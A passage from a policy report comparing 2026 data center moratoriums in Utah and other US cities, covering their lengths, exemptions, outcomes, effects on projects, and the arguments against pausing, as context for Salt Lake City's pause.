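In that case, MIDA and Salt Lake City would keep their present powers. The pause would still end on 16 May, and the council could not count on the state to regulate a data center whose developer applied the next day. The governor could call a special session later in the year, but that would be too late for such an application.

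## Data center pauses in other places and what followed

At least eight local governments in Utah paused data centers between May and November 2026, with Salt Lake City the last to do so. Cities in other states also adopted pauses, and most of the councils outside Utah extended theirs as the deadlines approached. Box Elder County replaced its pause with permanent rules, while Minneapolis's pause expired without a replacement. Salt Lake City probably can't count on an extension, because a second temporary ban would be hard to defend under Utah law.

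### Other pauses in Utah

Several of the Utah pauses responded to Stratos, a campus in Box Elder County that could have up to nine gigawatts of its own generating capacity. The county passed its pause on 10 June, citing "a compelling, countervailing public interest" (KSL, *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*). Salt Lake City made the same finding in November. Neighboring Cache County had passed its own pause by 1 July, and *As data centers weigh on Utahns’ minds, another county has hit pause* (Marchant, 2026) also traced that decision to Stratos.

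Logan, the largest city in Cache County, used the other ground that section 10-20-504 allows. Its council found in *Ordinance No. 26-12* that data centers were "currently unregulated" in the city's ordinances. The state law refers to an unregulated area, so a developer could argue that omitting one kind of building from a city's zoning code does not make the area unregulated. Salt Lake City could not have used this ground because its zoning tables listed data centers by name.

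Clearfield's council paused data centers on 8 September, although nobody had asked to build one there. Mayor Mark Shepherd told the Standard-Examiner that none of the city's zones allowed data centers. A developer would have needed the council's approval anyway, so the pause changed very little. Salt Lake City's pause, by contrast, suspended a right that owners in the business park district had.

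Salt Lake County's September pause covers only unincorporated land, so it does not apply to Qlevr's site. The Salt Lake Tribune reported that county staff were to consider every legal option for permanent rules.

Pauses in two other counties end before Salt Lake City's. Iron County (2026) paused both solar power plants and data centers in May, so its 180 days must have run out by late November, and it is unclear what replaced the pause. The pause in Grand County, which includes Moab, lasts until 3 January. Its commissioners agreed in November to spend up to $5,000 on two alternative drafts, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah county is spending $5K to help it decide if it* (2026). One would ban data centers as far as state law permits, and the other would allow smaller ones.

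### Pauses in other states

Cities elsewhere disagreed about whether small data centers were a problem. Seattle's moratorium covers only data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 20 megawatts. It followed reports that four companies wanted to build five data centers there with a combined demand of 369 megawatts, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Council member Eddie Lin said the city's smaller data centers served hospitals, universities and 911 call centers. Qlevr's Northpoint building would probably draw at most a quarter of Seattle's threshold.

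Minneapolis exempted data centers under 350,000 square feet from its six-month moratorium, but only in its downtown core, where some council members hoped they would fill empty buildings. Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) reported that the sponsors had wanted a year with no exemptions. Warren, Ohio, adopted a one-year moratorium that applies to any project above 1,000 square feet, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Warren OKs one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

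Most of the larger cities also protected projects that had already started. Denver's pause does not affect projects underway or operating data centers (Mile High CRE, *City Council Enacts Moratorium on Data Center Development*). Charlotte, North Carolina, exempted developments with valid building permits and complete applications (The Real Deal, *Charlotte giving red light to data center projects for 150 days*, 2026). Tulsa, Oklahoma, exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, the only major data center then planned in its county (Morgan, *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*).

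Cleveland paused new standalone data centers and the expansion of existing ones, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). Signal Cleveland reported that companies could still run their own in-house data centers. The pause in Lansing, Michigan, runs from 27 July to 25 January 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*.

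The table compares these pauses with Salt Lake City's. The end dates for Logan and Clearfield are estimates, counted as 180 days from each city's vote.

| Place | Passed in 2026 | Length | Size threshold | Exemptions | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Elder County | 10 June | 180 days | None reported | Stratos | Replaced by permanent rules on 2 December |
| Logan | 30 June | 180 days | None | None | Ends about 27 December |
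| Clearfield | 8 September | Up to 180 days | None reported | None reported | Ends by 7 March 2027 |
| Salt Lake County | September | Probably 180 days | Unclear | Land inside cities | County is drafting rules |
| Seattle | After April | Unclear, with a possible six-month extension | 20 megavolt-amperes | Smaller data centers | Unclear |
| Denver | 18 May | One year | None reported | Projects underway | Due to end in May 2027 |
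| Minneapolis | May | Six months | 350,000 sq ft downtown, apparently none elsewhere | Smaller projects downtown | Lapsed on 21 November |
| Tulsa | Date unclear | Until 31 December | None reported | Two phases of Project Anthem | Due to end on 31 December |
| Charlotte | June | 150 days | None reported | Projects with permits and complete applications | Extended through October 2027 |
| Cleveland | 15 July | Three months | None reported | In-house data centers | Extension planned in October, vote unconfirmed |
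| Lansing | July | 182 days | None reported | None reported | Ends 25 January 2027 |
| Salt Lake City | 17 November | 180 days | None reported | None reported | Ends 16 May 2027 |

### What happened when the time ran out

Box Elder County finished its permanent rules five days before its deadline. The rules ban large data centers on unincorporated land and allow those that need less than 10 megawatts of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, KSL reported. The smaller ones must be in a suitable zone, follow new guidelines and go through a county review. On the same day, the commissioners zoned the parts of the county that had never been zoned, mostly for agriculture.

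A building like Qlevr's could meet both of Box Elder County's limits if it used closed-loop cooling. With evaporative cooling, it would need at least five times the water the county allows. The county's water limit of ten acre-feet a year is about 8,900 gallons a day, less than a twentieth of Salt Lake City's limit. The county has shown that a local government can, within 180 days, write a water limit strict enough to determine the cooling method even for a small data center.

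Minneapolis had a draft ordinance ready in time, but the council and mayor couldn't agree on it. On 12 November, the council voted 7–6 to limit new data centers to existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts. Earlier in the meeting, it had added a requirement that the council approve each project, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, calling it "a de facto ban", according to Fitzgerald's *Minneapolis data center ordinance vetoed by mayor* (2026). Frey said he would have signed the staff's original version.

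On 20 November, the Minneapolis council failed to get the nine votes it needed to override the veto. McBride (2026) reported in *Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails* that the pause expired the next day with no new rules. The council plans to vote on another set of rules on 17 December, three days after a planning commission hearing, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). That would leave almost four weeks with neither a pause nor new rules. It is unclear whether anyone applied to build a data center during that time.

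A similar gap would be riskier in Salt Lake City, where one complete application could entitle a project to the old zoning. In Minnesota, an application alone is generally not enough for that, and large projects may also need a state environmental review before getting a permit. Salt Lake City's council could face the same dispute as Minneapolis, since case-by-case approval is one of its options for the permanent rules.

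Under the original proposal, Cleveland's data center pause would have lasted until May 2027, but the council cut it to three months. Members disagreed about whether that was long enough. Shah wanted a year and, according to News 5 Cleveland, said, "We can't even get our streetlights fixed in three months." Kazy replied that if the council couldn't get the rules right in 90 days, it never would.

*Cleveland readies to extend pause on new data centers* (Castele, 2026) reported on 12 October, four days before Cleveland's pause was due to end, that a council member wanted 90 more days to write the rules. Two days later, *Cleveland City Council Set to Extend Data Center Moratorium to Early 2027* (Oprea, 2026) reported that the council was about to extend the pause into early 2027. The ordinance allows only three extra months, so an extension would end in mid-January.

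Charlotte's council voted unanimously in late October to extend its pause. Members said they were waiting mainly for the state to act, according to WSOC TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). The pause will now end in October 2027, according to Alex's *Charlotte Extends Data Center Moratorium Until 2027* (2026), so it will last about 16 months instead of five. Salt Lake City should have less reason to extend its pause, because Utah's legislative session ends in March, more than two months before the pause does.

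Other councils also gave themselves more time:

- Lexington, Kentucky, extended its pause through October 2027 by 11 votes to none, according to LEX 18's *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027* (2026). The council was also preparing to restart its work on the rules, as Snyder (2026), in *Lexington city council fast-tracks action to prohibit data center development*, reported.
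- Reno, Nevada, extended a pause from May until 31 August 2027, according to Young, in *Reno extends moratorium on new data centers through August 2027*.
- Howland, an Ohio township, extended its 180-day pause in November so that its zoning commission could do more research, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Howland extends data center moratorium* (2026).
- Niles, a nearby city, extended its own pause the same month, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Niles passes data center moratorium extension* (2026).
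- Vienna, another township in the area, added 60 days in August even though its rules were almost finished, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Vienna extends data center moratorium* (2026).

Seven of these nine pauses led to an extension, counting the one Cleveland plans. One led to permanent rules and one lapsed. These cases come from news coverage and are not a representative sample. Local papers may pay less attention to a council that adopts its rules on schedule.

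Salt Lake City's chance of finishing may be better than the one in nine this count implies, because a council that can easily extend a pause has less reason to hurry, and Utah limits pauses to 180 days. Box Elder County and Salt Lake City, which was working on its water rule, were both under that limit this year, and both finished with five days left. These two cases suggest that a fixed deadline helps, though they are a small sample. Logan and Grand County will provide two more by early January.

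### What became of the projects

The pauses stopped or delayed few of the projects that had worried residents:

| Project | Outcome | Effect of the pause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratos, Box Elder County | Can still go ahead | None, exempt | KSL |
| CoreSite, Denver | Under construction | None, exempt | Mile High CRE |
| Project Anthem, Tulsa | First two phases can go ahead | None on those phases | Morgan |
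| Qlevr, Inver Grove Heights | Exempted after Qlevr sued | Brief delay | MPR News |
| Deep Green, Lansing | Withdrawn in April | None, withdrawn before the pause | Michigan Public |
| Former newspaper printing plant, Minneapolis | Developer dropped its plan to buy the building | Unclear | MPR News |
| American Tower and PowerHouse, Charlotte | Subject to the pause in June | Probably delayed | The Real Deal |

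Only the pauses in Charlotte and Inver Grove Heights seem to have delayed any of these projects. Qlevr's lawsuit in Inver Grove Heights ended in a settlement.

Public pressure seems to have worked in Minneapolis, where the printing plant stands beside apartment buildings. MPR News reported that the developer backed out after a strong public reaction. This somewhat supports Petro's plan to use persuasion in Northpoint, but the Minneapolis developer had not yet bought the building, so withdrawing probably cost it little.

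In May, two months before its moratorium passed, Cleveland refused a permit for a much larger project, a $1.6 billion, 150-megawatt campus. The developer had applied a week after a council member introduced the moratorium bill, according to WYSU's *Cleveland rejects permit for hyperscale data center in Slavic Village* (2026). He must have started planning a project of that size well before then, but the proposed ban may have made him file sooner. NEOtrans' *Cleveland’s proposed Data Center moratorium in a race against time, technology* raised the possibility that the city would approve new projects under its old code before the council could act.

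The timing in Cleveland supports Salt Lake City's decision to vote within a day of announcing its ban.

### The case against pausing

Opponents most often argue that a pause discourages investment. Michael Rainville, a Minneapolis council member, said developers put their money "in a city where they have confidence", Daily Planet DC reported. Some Tulsa council members wanted a shorter pause so that the city would not seem "closed for business". The Greater Cleveland Partnership, a business group, opposed any moratorium and called data centers essential infrastructure, according to Axios' *Cleveland pumps the brakes on data centers* (2026).

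Cities that need the tax revenue could lose the most by pausing data centers. In Minneapolis, a downtown building with a data center sold this year for $235 million, more than eight times its assessed value in early 2025. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer said the higher value could raise the building's city taxes from $250,000 to $2 million. At Northpoint, by contrast, developers already want to build warehouses, so the land would probably not stay empty without a data center.

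Lansing council member Ryan Kost replied that a pause does not single out a city as hostile when many of its neighbors have one too. That may be true of a short pause, but Charlotte's developers expected to wait 150 days and will now wait more than a year. Cleveland chose three months to avoid stifling growth, then prepared to double the length. These extensions support the critics, because investors can plan around a fixed delay more easily than one that keeps growing. Utah's limit should make Salt Lake City's pause less damaging in this respect.

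The second argument is that pauses push data centers into places with weaker rules. Some Lansing residents worried about losing projects to other cities. Nicole Keway Biber of Clean Water Action, an environmental group, listed protections she wanted, including stronger noise rules, and said that if these protections drove a data center company away, "then good".

Her answer makes sense for noise, which affects only people nearby. It is less convincing for electricity prices or regional water supplies, since a project in the next town could have the same effect. Seattle has a better case on electricity than Salt Lake City because it owns its utility. If Seattle turns away a large customer, its own ratepayers avoid any costs that customer would have added.

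None of the projects described here is known to have moved to another city because of a pause. But pauses do seem to spread. Warren, Niles, Howland and Vienna are all in the same Ohio county. Their councils may have feared becoming the easiest place to build, or they may have heard the same complaints from residents. If pauses keep spreading, developers will have fewer places with weak rules to move to.

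Jeremy Garza, the only Lansing council member to vote against the pause, objected that it singled out one industry. He said other companies also cause noise and water problems, and asked why the city didn't restrict all development in the same way. His colleague Trini Pehlivanoglu answered that the city needed time to define data centers and write suitable rules.

That reply is strongest in places like Clearfield or Grand County, where the codes don't cover data centers, and weaker in Salt Lake City, which had permitted them for years and limited their water use. Garza's objection is also hard to dismiss in Northpoint, where residents have complained for years about warehouses that the pause still allows. Noise gives the council a better reason to treat data centers separately, because their cooling fans run all night.

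A city can also write rules without a pause. Shillcock (2026) reported in *Columbus City Council pursues data center rules despite ban demands* that Columbus, Ohio, chose this course in July, proposing rules on water use and sewer connections despite calls for a ban. This approach avoids deterring investors but gives developers time to apply under the old code. In November, the city council in St. Cloud, Minnesota, instead rejected proposed rules and voted 4–3 to consider a one-year moratorium, according to Marohn (2026) in *St. Cloud rejects new rules for data centers, moves closer to moratorium*.

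Some people who want stricter rules are skeptical of pauses too. The GES Coalition, a community group in Denver, warned that the city's one-year pause "must not become a lobbyist waiting room". Solis reported in *Reno City Council extends data center moratorium* that critics called the extension political because the council voted a week before an election in which two of its members were running for mayor. The outcomes so far give skeptics reason to worry, since most of the pauses that reached a deadline gave governments more time, but few had yet produced rules.

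### What is unusual about Salt Lake City's pause

Like Salt Lake City, New Orleans City Council (2026) paused data centers because of a single project, in its case a January pause over a proposal in New Orleans East. But many of the other pauses were reactions to much larger projects or came before anyone had applied. Salt Lake City's Northpoint project would probably draw no more than five megawatts, and its permit application was already five months old.

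Salt Lake City also had more rules on data centers than several of the other places, so its council had to ban a use it had previously approved. Logan and Clearfield, by contrast, were adding rules that their codes lacked.

Charlotte and Denver told developers which existing projects could continue. Reporting on Salt Lake City's ordinance mentions no exemption for existing projects, so Qlevr has to rely on state law or the existing agreement.

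American Tower's 40,000-square-foot project in Charlotte is the closest in size to Qlevr's, and neighbors there also objected to its location, beside a nature preserve. But American Tower needed a zoning change, so Charlotte's council would have had a vote on the project even without a pause, while Salt Lake City's council had no vote on Qlevr's.
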